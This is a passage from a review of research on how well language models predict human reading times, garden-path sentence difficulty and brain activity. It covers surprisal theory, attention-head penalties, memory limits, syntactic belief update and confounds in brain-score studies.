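They also tried to stop the heads from forming. To discourage attention along grammatical links, they added a penalty to the training loss:

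L = L_LM + λ × Σ αᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of grammatically linked words

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight between the two words, and λ sets the penalty's strength. By the end of training, two-layer models with this penalty generally predicted reading times better than models without it. On Natural Stories, their predictive power levelled off or kept rising instead of falling. A similar penalty on copying had mixed effects, and on the fourth dataset, MECO, it worsened the fit to reading times.

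The penalty on grammatical attention also lowered the models' scores on BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, so the models that predicted reading times better in this experiment were worse at grammar.

### Remembering more than a reader does

Oh and Linzen argue that large models predict words too well because they have much better memories than people. The paper distinguishes long-term memory of the training text from short-term memory of the passage so far.

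The sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" illustrates the role of long-term memory, because the last word is easy to predict only for a reader who knows where Presley was born. An English-speaking child has met at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, a tiny fraction of a large model's training text. A model can also memorise some passages after seeing them only a few times.

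Gruteke Klein and colleagues had participants read two of the articles twice. When the language models' context included the first reading, surprisals in the second reading were close to zero and did not predict reading times. Surprisals computed without the first reading still predicted them. Readers speed up the second time, but they evidently don't remember the article word for word, whereas a transformer can copy from the earlier text.

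If memory is the problem, a model that forgets should predict reading times better. Oh and Linzen cite experiments in which predictions improved when a model saw only a few recent words or attended more to them. But Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, found that building forgetting into training made predictions worse.

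The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on 10 or 100 million words, much of it speech to children or text written for them. In half the models, attention weights stayed intact for roughly the last ten tokens and faded with distance beyond that. Each of these models was paired with one that had normal attention, started from the same weights and was trained on the same text in the same order. The table gives the average effect of the fading.

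| | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on BLiMP (points) | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| ΔLL on Natural Stories | −176 | −98 |
| ΔLL on Dundee | −17 | −18 |

Forgetting also lowered the models' loss slightly. The models became better at predicting words and at grammar, but worse at predicting reading times. Their reading-time predictions worsened most on rare words, as in the larger models of Oh and colleagues, but the regressions didn't systematically underestimate how long people spent on those words. Neither excessive knowledge of rare words nor too much training text can explain this result.

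Thamma and Heilbron point out that one of the earlier studies adjusted the rate of forgetting to fit reading times, and that another used a different rate for each attention head. Their result does not refute Oh and Linzen's argument, which concerns models trained on far more text than people ever read. In the small models, more training text still tended to improve the match with readers. The experiment shows that a plausible form of forgetting doesn't automatically make a model more like a reader.

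Forgetting and the penalty on grammatical attention had opposite effects on grammar scores, but in both experiments the models with higher grammar scores predicted reading times less well. A good match with reading times is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned grammar.

### Do readers rely on short word sequences?

Michaelov and Levy propose a fourth explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, that reading times on ordinary text mostly reflect the statistics of single words and short sequences. On this view, language models predict reading times best during the phase of training when their predictions resemble those statistics.

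They first calculated n-gram surprisals from six collections of text, the largest with trillions of tokens. On Provo, an eye-tracking dataset of short English passages, reading times correlated best with unigram and bigram surprisal, and less well with each longer n-gram. Using more text did not weaken the correlation for unigrams and bigrams. If too much data were harmful in itself, these simple counts should also have become worse at predicting reading times.

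They then followed three families of transformers through training. At each checkpoint, they calculated how strongly a model's surprisals correlated with n-gram surprisals and with reading times. The table shows how closely these two correlations rose and fell together when reading time was measured as gaze duration. GECO is a dataset of 14 people reading an Agatha Christie novel.

| Models | Provo, unigram | Provo, bigram | Provo, trigram | GECO, unigram | GECO, bigram | GECO, trigram |
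| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemstone | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.959 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.970 |
| Open GPT-2 | 0.772 | 0.989 | 0.918 | 0.643 | 0.974 | 0.945 |
| Pythia | 0.743 | 0.993 | 0.952 | 0.377 | 0.967 | 0.957 |

The correlation for bigrams is at least 0.967 in every case. It is much lower for word frequency alone in two of the three families, so the match depends on which words tend to follow which.

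Michaelov and Levy also suggest that readers might depend on short sequences because they have so little time. Suppose the eyes move from "cabinet" to "are". They stay on "cabinet" for 250 ms, take up to 40 ms to jump, and stay on "are" for another 250 ms. The brain needs at least 110 ms to prepare the next jump, so it has to start preparing about 430 ms after the eyes first landed on "cabinet" (Michaelov and Levy put the limit at 450 ms). But the N400, the brain response linked to activating a word's representation, lasts from about 300 to 500 ms after the word appears, and responses linked to fitting the word into the sentence come later. The eyes would often have to leave "are" before the reader had fully interpreted "cabinet". Readers can make predictions from word sequences sooner, because they only need to have recognised the words.

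The argument makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't establish it. Readers pick up some information about a word before their eyes reach it, so they have more time than this calculation allows. High correlations between two curves that rise and fall together are also weaker evidence than they seem, because anything else that changes at the same point in training would correlate with both. In Pythia, the resemblance to bigrams peaks at around step 1,000, just when the specialised heads appear and shortly before larger models start to outperform smaller ones on rare words. Aoyama and Wilcox changed when the heads appeared by varying the batch size, but this may have shifted the n-gram phase too.

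Michaelov and Levy don't claim that people use only n-grams. Words that are far apart can affect reading, but writers usually try to make their sentences easy to follow, so these effects may be hard to detect in averages over ordinary text.

### Looking inside the model

Surprisal reduces what a model has computed about a word to one number, so the model's internal representations might predict reading times better. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing for Reading Times* with mGPT, a multilingual transformer with 24 layers. For each layer, they fitted a linear regression, with penalties against overfitting, to predict a word's reading time from its vector of 2,048 numbers. They compared these predictions with those from surprisal on Provo and on the MECO passages in five languages.

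The table shows how much each method reduced the average squared error compared with a baseline regression, in squared milliseconds. A negative number means the error increased. For the vectors, the table gives the result from the best layer.

| Text | Gaze duration, surprisal | Gaze duration, vectors | Total time, surprisal | Total time, vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English (Provo) | 40 | 57 | 291 | 198 |
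| English (MECO) | 51 | 140 | 605 | 915 |
| Greek | 276 | 159 | 1,080 | 914 |
| Hebrew | 51 | 21 | 622 | 1,432 |
| Russian | 89 | 4 | 620 | 438 |
| Turkish | 187 | −14 | 1,643 | 973 |

The vectors did better than surprisal on first fixations in every language except Turkish, usually with one of the first few layers. Tsipidi and colleagues conclude that early layers are better for the early stages of reading and surprisal is better for total reading time. But surprisal was not better for total reading time on the English and Hebrew texts in MECO, and early layers were better for gaze duration only in English. The gains also varied a lot between test splits, and choosing the best of 24 layers after seeing the results favours the vectors.

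Since an early layer's vector mostly reflects the word itself, its advantage on first fixations may come from information about spelling or word type that the baseline lacks, rather than from information about the sentence. Tsipidi and colleagues showed that the regressions did better than ones trained on shuffled reading times, which rules out some chance associations. A comparison with a randomly initialised network, which they didn't have the resources to run, would have shown more clearly what pre-training contributes.

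The logit lens is another way to use an internal layer. It applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer's vector to compute surprisals for that layer. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) summarises studies in which surprisals from shallow layers best predicted fast measures such as gaze duration, while those from deeper layers were better for slower responses. In mGPT, though, logit-lens surprisals were usually most useful in the last few layers.

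### Is surprisal theory testable?

The reversal also raises a question about surprisal theory itself. If a model that predicts text better can be worse at predicting reading times, whose probabilities does the theory refer to? Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that without an answer the theory can fit any result. Given the difficulty d of each possible next word, we can always construct a language model q that matches it:

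q(word | context) = exp(−d(word)) ÷ Σ exp(−d(v)), summed over all possible next words v

Suppose that, absurdly, readers found "asleep" the easiest continuation of "The keys to the cabinet" and "are" the hardest. With only three possible words and natural logarithms, the construction gives:

| Next word | Difficulty | exp(−difficulty) | Probability | Surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| asleep | 1 | 0.368 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
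| is | 2 | 0.135 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| are | 3 | 0.050 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

Each surprisal equals the difficulty minus 0.59, so the relationship is linear. The constant can differ between contexts, which the theory allows. Cotterell proves that the construction gives a valid language model under mild conditions.

Cotterell argues that most researchers have assumed that the right probabilities for predicting reading times are those of the process that produced the training text. If that were so, the model that predicts text best should also predict reading times best, and the decline in how well larger models predict reading times is evidence that it doesn't. Cotterell proposes basing the model on independent facts about readers, such as the limits of their memory.

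Defenders could reply that the decline comes from looking only at the final layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) found that middle layers of larger models still matched human reading times well. Cotterell answers that this doesn't save the assumption, because the assumption concerns the model's predictions of text, which come from the final layer. Defenders could also say that readers predict as well as their limited memory and attention allow. Cotterell accepts this, provided defenders specify the limits in advance, because otherwise they can explain any failure by adding another limit.

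A broader defence is that no theory makes predictions without extra assumptions. Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, predicts little until someone specifies the forces. Cotterell agrees, but argues that a good research programme also predicts new facts. Astronomers used Newton's laws to locate Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain the orbit of Mercury, and never found it. Cotterell thinks retraining language models on reading times whenever their predictions fail looks more like the search for Vulcan.

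The proof does not rule out ordinary tests with a fixed model. If a researcher chooses GPT-2 in advance and uses it to predict the reading times of new people, the prediction can still be wrong. But the researcher can then attribute the failure to GPT-2 and keep the theory.

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object to treating language models as interchangeable. They compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa on sentences that people had completed with a word of their own. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92, but the logit lens showed that the probability of the words people chose rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia and changed sharply at the end in GPT-2. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that each model is a different hypothesis about how prediction works, so a good match with reading times is not enough reason to choose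 one. Some of the difference between the models may come from the lens, because it applies a scoring step trained for the last layer to earlier layers, where it may not work as well.

They also point out that the original release of Natural Stories misaligned the reading times by one word, an error its maintainers announced in May 2025. Surprisal had predicted these times well for years, even though researchers were attributing them to the wrong words. This may be partly because a difficult word often slows reading of the next one too, which is why many regressions include the previous word's properties. The decline in larger models doesn't depend on this dataset, since Oh and colleagues also found it in three eye-tracking datasets.

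Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also criticise Oh and Linzen's proposal to limit models' memories, because it turns human behaviour into a benchmark for models to match. In response to their more general argument, Cotterell says that any test of an abstract theory needs a particular model, and that they give no criterion for which models are too opaque to use. Cotterell would also accept a limit on memory if the evidence for it did not come from reading times. Thamma and Heilbron's experiment nearly meets this condition, since they based their forgetting curve on research into human memory and did not adjust it to the reading data. The resulting models predicted reading times worse, which counts against that account of memory in reading.

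## Sentences that mislead human readers

Difficult grammatical choices are rare in ordinary text, so psychologists also study garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one structure and then turn out to have another. In this example, the first reading fails at the word in bold:

- The girl fed the lamb **remained** relatively calm.

In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", the girl at first seems to be giving food to a lamb. But "remained" needs a subject, and the only one available is the girl, so "fed the lamb" must mean that someone fed lamb to her. Adding "who was" before "fed" makes this clear from the start. The garden-path effect is the extra time people spend on "remained" and the next few words when "who was" is missing.

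The three words before "remained" are the same in both versions, so a 4-gram model would assign it the same probability in each. But in sentences of this type, GPT-2's surprisal over "remained" and the next two words is about 4 bits higher in the misleading version. GPT-2 must therefore be using something earlier in the sentence, though this could be as simple as predicting another verb after "who was".

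### From surprisal to milliseconds

Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, measured the effect in 2,000 people, using self-paced reading. Each person read 52 test sentences mixed with 40 ordinary ones. The researchers fitted a regression to the ordinary sentences, predicting reading time from surprisal and from each word's length, frequency and position. If surprisal theory is right, the same slope should hold for misleading sentences:

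predicted slowdown = slope × (surprisal in the misleading version − surprisal in the clear version)

With GPT-2, one unit of surprisal added about 1.1 ms to the reading time of that word and of the next, and 0.6 ms to the one after. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, simplify this to about 2 ms per bit, so a difference of 4 bits predicts a slowdown of 8 ms. People actually took over 300 ms longer to read the same three words, nearly 40 times the prediction. At that rate, a 300 ms slowdown would require a difference of 150 bits, which would make the words about 10⁴⁵ times less probable in the misleading version.

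The table shows the human slowdown on the word after "remained", where it was largest, for three types of sentence.

| Misleading version | Clear version | Slowdown (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The girl fed the lamb **remained** relatively calm | The girl who was fed the lamb … | 202 |
| When the girl attacked the lamb **remained** relatively calm | When the girl attacked, the lamb … | 150 |
| The girl found the lamb **remained** relatively calm | The girl found that the lamb … | 64 |

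By comparison, a grammatical error such as "the doctors stops" slowed people by only 57 ms. GPT-2 and a recurrent network both predicted that the misleading versions would take longer to read, but they greatly underestimated the slowdowns and didn't reproduce the order of difficulty. Huang and colleagues concluded that word prediction is probably not enough to explain how people process syntax. People's expectations may instead differ from the models', in which case better probabilities might predict the slowdowns accurately.

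### Fewer readings at once

One possible difference is that models keep more parses (possible structures for the words so far) in play than people do. A reader who has dropped the right parse before reaching "remained" should find the word more surprising. The probability of a word is an average over the parses still in play:

P(word) = Σ P(word | parse) × P(parse)

Suppose the wrong parse has a probability of 0.95 and the right one 0.05, and "remained" has a probability of 0.0005 under the wrong parse and 0.02 under the right one. The overall probability of "remained" is then about 0.0015, or 9.4 bits of surprisal. With only the wrong parse, the surprisal is 11 bits.

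Researchers can't easily limit the parses in GPT-2, because any parses it has are implicit in its vectors. Timkey and colleagues instead trained 20 recurrent neural network grammars on text that a program had already parsed. These models predict the next word and the next step in building a parse tree. After each word, the researchers kept only the k most probable parses, for values of k from 1 to 1,000.

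Limiting the parses increased the predicted effect, which was usually largest when the models kept between 2 and 10. It was smallest with a single parse, because the models then parsed even the clear versions badly. But the predictions stayed far below the human slowdowns at every setting. The same models predicted reading times on ordinary sentences better when they kept more parses, with little gain beyond about 25. If people could keep only a fixed number of parses, the same number should give the best match on both kinds of sentence.

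In the most extreme test, the researchers took the 1,000 most probable parses and kept only those that fit the wrong reading. The predicted slowdown was still far too small. The models gave "remained" too high a probability even under a reading that makes it ungrammatical, so a different way of choosing parses wouldn't solve the problem.

Even if GPT-2 keeps more parses than people do, which this result doesn't establish, the difference wouldn't explain the gap. The result also shows that a small rise in surprisal is weak evidence that a model lacks grammar, because these models build explicit trees, yet their word probabilities barely reflect the initial misreading. A specific verb such as "remained" is hard to predict even in the clear version, which leaves less room for its surprisal to rise.

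### Revising beliefs about structure

A second explanation is that the difficulty comes from changing one's mind about the structure, whatever the probability of the word that forces the change. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, measure the size of this change. Let q(t) be the probability of a tree t before the new word and p(t) its probability afterwards. The trees contain no words, only links between positions in the sentence. The syntactic belief update is the Rényi divergence between the two distributions:

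D_α = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ p(t) × (p(t) ÷ q(t))^(α − 1), summed over all trees t

The setting α determines how much weight the measure gives to the most probable trees. Suppose there are only two trees, and "remained" lowers the wrong one from 0.95 to 0.1 and raises the right one from 0.05 to 0.9. With α = 2, the update is

log₂(0.1² ÷ 0.95 + 0.9² ÷ 0.05) ≈ 4.0 bits

In the clear version, the reader already has the right tree and the update is close to zero.

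As α approaches 1, the measure becomes one of two parts that add up to surprisal. The other part is how unexpected the word still is after the reader has revised the structure. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" end with similar structural updates, but "table" is much more surprising, so we can't tell from a word's probability alone how much the structure changed.

Zhou and colleagues estimated the probabilities by fine-tuning RoBERTa on hand-parsed sentences with the later words masked. They compared three measures: belief update, ordinary surprisal, and an intermediate one that predicts each word's grammatical category. Only belief update reproduced the human order of difficulty, with "fed" sentences hardest and "found" sentences easiest. Ordinary surprisal made "fed" sentences about as easy as "found" ones. The predicted slowdowns moved closer to the human ones as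 α increased but remained too small, especially when the researchers fitted the regression only to ordinary sentences.

Ordering three items correctly is a modest test, because a random ranking would be right one time in six. The researchers also report that a different annotation scheme and a related family of measures often failed to reproduce the human pattern. Belief update also did not predict which sentences within a type were hardest, and the measure based on grammatical categories generally did better at this. Differences within a type can be large, and in Huang and colleagues' data the slowdown for individual "attacked" sentences ranged from 59 to 258 ms.

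Some of the shortfall may come from the parser. In a preliminary analysis, Zhou and colleagues made the parser assign almost all probability to the correct structure after the word "remained", and the predictions no longer fell short for "fed" and "found" sentences. But the regression in this analysis used reading times from the misleading sentences themselves, which makes it easier to match the size of the effect.

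If belief update is the right explanation, a model could encode a large change in structure that its word probabilities barely reflect. The experiment doesn't establish that pre-trained models do this, because RoBERTa learned to assign probabilities to trees from labelled examples, much as a probe does.

### Training a model to be more surprised

A third possibility is that surprisal theory is right and ordinary models simply have the wrong probabilities. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, tested whether any neural model could have the right ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences from the same dataset to minimise

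L = average of (actual time − predicted time)² + λ × (change in slopes)²

The second term penalises changes in the regression's slopes. Without it, the model could predict the right slowdowns by lowering surprisal everywhere else, which would make the slopes steeper.

The training set averaged only 1,645 words. The test sentences had different ambiguous verbs and different words at the critical point. The table gives the share of the human slowdown that the smallest GPT-2 predicted on the word after "remained".

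| Type of sentence | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "fed" | 7 | 73 |
| "attacked" | 15 | 73 |
| "found" | 19 | 83 |

The fine-tuned model also put the three types in the right order and predicted reading times better on three collections of ordinary text. But fine-tuning raised its perplexity from 53 to 80 on one of those collections and lowered its accuracy on the BLiMP minimal pairs from 82% to 80%.

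Training on one type also helped with the others. Training only on "fed" sentences raised the predicted slowdown from 9.6 to 51.5 ms for "found" sentences and from 18.1 to 48.9 ms for "attacked" ones. GPT-2 may therefore already have encoded something common to all three types, which fine-tuning connected more strongly to its word probabilities. But the misleading versions also share a surface pattern: a verb followed by "the lamb" and another verb, with no "that", comma or "who was" to signal the structure. A model could learn to assign this pattern a low probability without representing the change of structure.

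Yoshida and colleagues checked that their method couldn't fit arbitrary reading times. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", and the usual explanation is that the first puts more load on memory. Fine-tuning reproduced at most 22% of this effect, and in most cases it made predictions for ordinary text worse.

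This is a good reply to anyone who infers from GPT-2's failure that no language model could match the slowdown, but it is much weaker evidence that people's expectations resemble the fine-tuned model's. Cotterell had already proved that some language model can match almost any pattern of difficulty. Yoshida and colleagues worry that surprisal theory can't be tested if researchers may train the model however they like. They suggest restricting the training, for example to amounts of text a person could read, or requiring evidence that the brain represents the competing structures.

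Eye movements provide a more independent test. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading the same materials and compared them with 409 sets of surprisals from existing models. It distinguished between cases where readers moved on from a word and cases where they looked back. The figures below are averages over the three types of sentence. The model column gives GPT-2's prediction in the first row and the largest prediction from any model in the other rows.

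| Effect of the misleading version | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time on the critical word before moving on | +17 ms | +12 ms |
| Rate of looking back from the next word | +102% | +21% |
| Time from reaching the next word to passing it, if the reader looked back | +584 ms | +29 ms |

A curved relationship between surprisal and reading time can't fix this. Among words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits in GPT-2, the last measure averaged 802 ms in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in misleading ones. Any rule that predicts longer times for higher surprisals must be wrong about at least one of these averages.

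The researchers conclude that surprisal accounts for reading that proceeds normally, but that rereading takes extra effort, probably to repair the sentence's structure. If so, GPT-2's original probabilities may be about right, and fine-tuning on self-paced reading times makes its surprisal also reflect the repair. Even in forward reading, GPT-2 underestimated the slowdown on the word after the critical one in "fed" sentences, predicting 11 ms when people slowed by 33 ms. Some readers who moved on without rereading may also never have noticed the problem.

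### Do models misunderstand the sentences too?

Many readers end up with the wrong meaning. When Huang and colleagues asked questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?", people answered correctly only 44% of the time for "fed" sentences and 37% for "attacked" ones.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, put such questions to both people and models. A typical sentence was "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by "Did the man hunt the deer?" The researchers counted "no" as correct, because the sentence doesn't state what he hunted. They also changed the sentences in three ways:

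- **Order.** "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" removes the ambiguity.
- **Plausibility.** Replacing "deer" with "child" makes the noun an unlikely thing to hunt.
- **Type of verb.** In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", "washed" makes sense without an object, because the boy can wash himself.

Across all versions, people got 37% of these questions right, compared with 95% of simple ones such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 78% right. All three changes made people more accurate, and many models showed the same pattern. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

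Plausibility had a larger effect than word order on people's answers. With plausible nouns, the effect of order fell just short of significance (p = 0.065). Many wrong answers may therefore be reasonable guesses about what the man was hunting rather than parsing errors. The models' results on a second task are harder to explain this way. The models had to split each sentence in two, and a correct answer was "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all models scored above 90% on the reordered versions, and every model did worse on the misleading ones.

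Models can thus mistake the structure of a misleading sentence even when they are given the whole text. Surprisal at "ran" would not reveal this, because it measures only how unexpected the word was, not which reading the model settles on afterwards. The two measures also change differently with model size. In the comprehension test, larger models ranked items by difficulty more as people did, while in the eye-tracking study, larger models predicted smaller garden-path effects and matched people less well.

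## Predicting brain activity during language comprehension

Researchers also compare language models with brain recordings. A brain score measures how well a linear mapping from a model's representations of a text predicts the brain activity of people who read or hear it.

### How researchers compute a brain score

1. They record brain activity. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain called voxels. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes placed directly on the brain and is fast enough to give a value for every word. Many studies use only the language network, regions mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words.
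2. They run the model on the same text and take its vectors from one layer. One fMRI measurement covers several words, so they sum or average the token vectors, or keep only the last.
3. For each voxel or electrode, they fit a regression that predicts the recorded activity from the model's vectors.
4. They apply the regression to text they left out in step 3, and correlate the predicted activity with the recorded activity.
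5. Often they divide this correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any predictor could reach with such noisy recordings. They can estimate it from how well the recordings of different people agree. A correlation of 0.24 with a ceiling of 0.32 gives a score of 75%.

The usual method for step 3 is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ (y − w · x)² + λ × ‖w‖²

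where x is the model's vector and y the recorded activity. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, the regression could fit the noise in the recordings, since a vector from GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers and a typical experiment has a few hundred sentences.

### The claim that better predictors match the brain better

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models on three datasets using unpenalized regression. In the Pereira dataset, ten people read short passages during fMRI. In the Fedorenko dataset, five people with ECoG electrodes read 52 eight-word sentences. In the Blank dataset, five people listened to eight stories during fMRI.

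GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, did best overall. It scored close to 100% on Pereira and Fedorenko and 32% on Blank. The ceilings on the first two were only 0.32 and 0.17, so even a perfect score means the model predicts about 10% of the variation in the Pereira recordings and 3% in the Fedorenko recordings.

Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44), while performance on other language tasks did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. Even networks with random weights scored well above chance, which suggested that the transformer architecture contributes to their brain scores.

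### High scores without any words

The 2021 study assigned individual sentences to the training or test data at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training data. Signals in fMRI change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. If someone's signal happens to be high throughout a passage, a regression can learn this from three of the passage's sentences and predict the signal for the fourth based only on which passage it belongs to.

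Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, tested this using a model with no information about words. It gives neighbouring sentences in a passage similar vectors, and sentences in different passages unrelated ones. With random splits, it predicted the Pereira recordings better than GPT-2 XL. It accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments and 63% in the other.

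Holding out whole passages solves this problem, and the wordless model then scores zero by design. GPT-2 XL still predicts some activity, but the ranking of its layers nearly reverses. The middle layers, which do worst with random splits, do best when whole passages are held out.

Feghhi and colleagues then held out whole passages and compared ten untrained copies of GPT-2 XL with five numbers per sentence. Four give the sentence's position in its passage, and the fifth is its length in words. These five numbers accounted for 98% of the variance that the untrained networks explained in the first experiment and 100% in the second. Adding an untrained network to them didn't significantly improve the prediction for any voxel.

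An untrained network encodes sentence length because a function in its first layer turns random inputs into outputs with a positive average, so the sum over a sentence's tokens grows with the number of tokens. The network also adds a random vector for each position in the text. These vectors are the same for every passage, so sentences at the same place in different passages get similar representations. The scores of untrained networks on this dataset are therefore not evidence that the transformer architecture is brain-like.

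### What remains for the trained model

To find out what a trained GPT-2 XL adds, Feghhi and colleagues fitted regressions with simple features, with the model's vectors, and with both. They defined the share of the model's explained variance that the simple features account for as

1 − (R² with both − R² with simple features) ÷ R² with the model alone

R² is the share of variation in the held-out recordings that a regression explains. If the model alone explains 3%, the simple features alone 2.5% and both together 3.1%, the model adds 0.6 percentage points to what the simple features explain. This is 20% of the model's 3%, so the simple features account for the other 80%.

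Each row of the table adds one set of features to those above it.

| Features | First experiment (%) | Second experiment (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence length and position | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| Context-free word vectors | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| Vectors for word senses (a computer mouse or an animal) | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| Sentence structure | 89.9 | 97.8 |

Once the regression included all these features, adding GPT-2 XL raised the variance explained from 3.54% to 3.88% in the first experiment and from 5.76% to 5.79% in the second. For the word vectors in the table, the researchers had replaced pronouns with the nouns they stood for, which uses some context. But GloVe vectors without this step gave similar results, with 85% and 90% accounted for.

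Most of the match therefore needs no explanation higher on the ladder than co-occurrence. But the analysis attributes to the simple features all the variance they share with GPT-2 XL, even where the brain is responding to something more complex. In the Fedorenko recordings, for instance, activity in many electrodes rises from word to word, apparently as readers build up the meaning of the sentence, but a feature that only counts words also predicts this rise. The vectors for sentence structure also come from GPT-2 XL, averaged over 100 sentences with the same structure and different words, so the last row identifies part of the model's useful information rather than a simpler alternative to the model.

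### Stricter tests in 2026

The same research group later extended its analysis of the three datasets to 45 models. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, report these results for trained GPT-2 XL, again with whole passages, sentences or stories held out:

| Dataset | Simple features | Share accounted for | Recording sites that GPT-2 XL improved |
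| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pereira | Sentence position and length, GloVe | over 85% | 3.4% |
| Fedorenko | Word position | over 80% | 4.7% |
| Blank | Time since the story began, word rate | nearly 100% | none |

The Blank result contributes little because GPT-2 XL explains almost none of the variance in that data. The other two results also hold for three other models, including a recurrent one.

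Hadidi and colleagues also retested the link between word prediction and brain scores, using 36 of the original models. The link was significant only when they included GloVe and word2vec, which do badly on both measures. Among the 34 models that use context, better word prediction was not significantly associated with higher brain scores on any dataset. Models that read only from left to right, such as GPT-2, had no consistent advantage either. Their earlier lead on the Pereira dataset came partly from using only the last token's vector, which puts models like BERT at a disadvantage.

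This convincingly refutes the 2021 result on its own data, but its scope is limited. The datasets are small, and noise can hide a large model's contribution more easily than that of a five-number vector. Hadidi and colleagues point out that studies with longer stories and more data often find higher brain scores for models that predict words better. Of the 28 studies of other datasets they reviewed, only one had used random splits.

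Two studies by Xiao Jia applied stricter controls to newer recordings of people hearing stories and podcasts or watching films. To pass, a model's vectors had to predict brain activity better than the best of several controls, such as random vectors of the same length, the model's vectors shifted in time, and its vectors for text in shuffled order. None of 414 comparisons passed in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, May 2026), and 67 of 432 passed in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, June 2026).

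In the May study, only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with the recordings. Most of the failures therefore occurred because the model predicted nothing, rather than because a control explained a good prediction. Jia checked that the method could detect an artificial signal planted in the data. But the best of several noisy controls will sometimes score high by luck, so the method can also reject models that add something real.

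Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, calculated how much each of the last ten words contributed to a model's prediction of the next one. In fMRI recordings of 147 people listening to stories, these contributions explained variance in brain activity that sound and word rate did not. But the match was closest in the primary auditory cortex, which mainly processes sound, so it isn't clear evidence that the model and the brain share representations of grammar or meaning.

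Vector length is another possible confound, since larger models give the regression more numbers to work with. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, describes one that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size. In that comparison, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) still found correlations with fMRI recordings after reducing the number of dimensions, so long vectors don't explain the whole match.

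### Prediction, general features or abstraction

Researchers disagree about what causes the remaining match between models and brains. According to the prediction account, they match because both constantly predict the next word. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* reports that people's guesses about the next word match GPT-2's when both have enough context, and that brain activity contains information about a word before the person hears it. The second finding could also arise because neighbouring words tend to be related. Activity caused by "salt" could help predict the vector for "pepper" even if the brain wasn't predicting the next word.

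*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2022) proposes that language models match brain activity because they learn general-purpose features. By predicting words, a model learns features such as parts of speech and topics, which a brain would also need to understand language, whether or not it predicts words. On this account, models that predict words better tend to have higher brain scores because they have learned more of these features.

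A more specific version places the useful features in the middle layers. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) start by observing that a model's last layer predicts the next word best, but layers 40 to 70% of the way through predict brain activity best. They propose that the first half of a model builds abstract features of the text, and the second half narrows them down to a prediction of the next word.

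The study measures how rich a layer's features are by their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the layer's vectors vary locally. For example, points on a crumpled sheet of paper lie in three-dimensional space but have an intrinsic dimension of 2. Linear probes for meaning also did best near the layers where intrinsic dimension peaked.

The recordings came from three people who each heard about 20 hours of podcasts during fMRI, and from nine people with ECoG electrodes who heard one 30-minute podcast. The table shows how two properties of a layer correlated with its brain score across six text models. If prediction explained the match, the correlations in the first row should be close to −1, because lower surprisal means better prediction.

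| Property of the layer | fMRI | ECoG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprisal of the next word | −0.63 | −0.31 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.88 | 0.83 |

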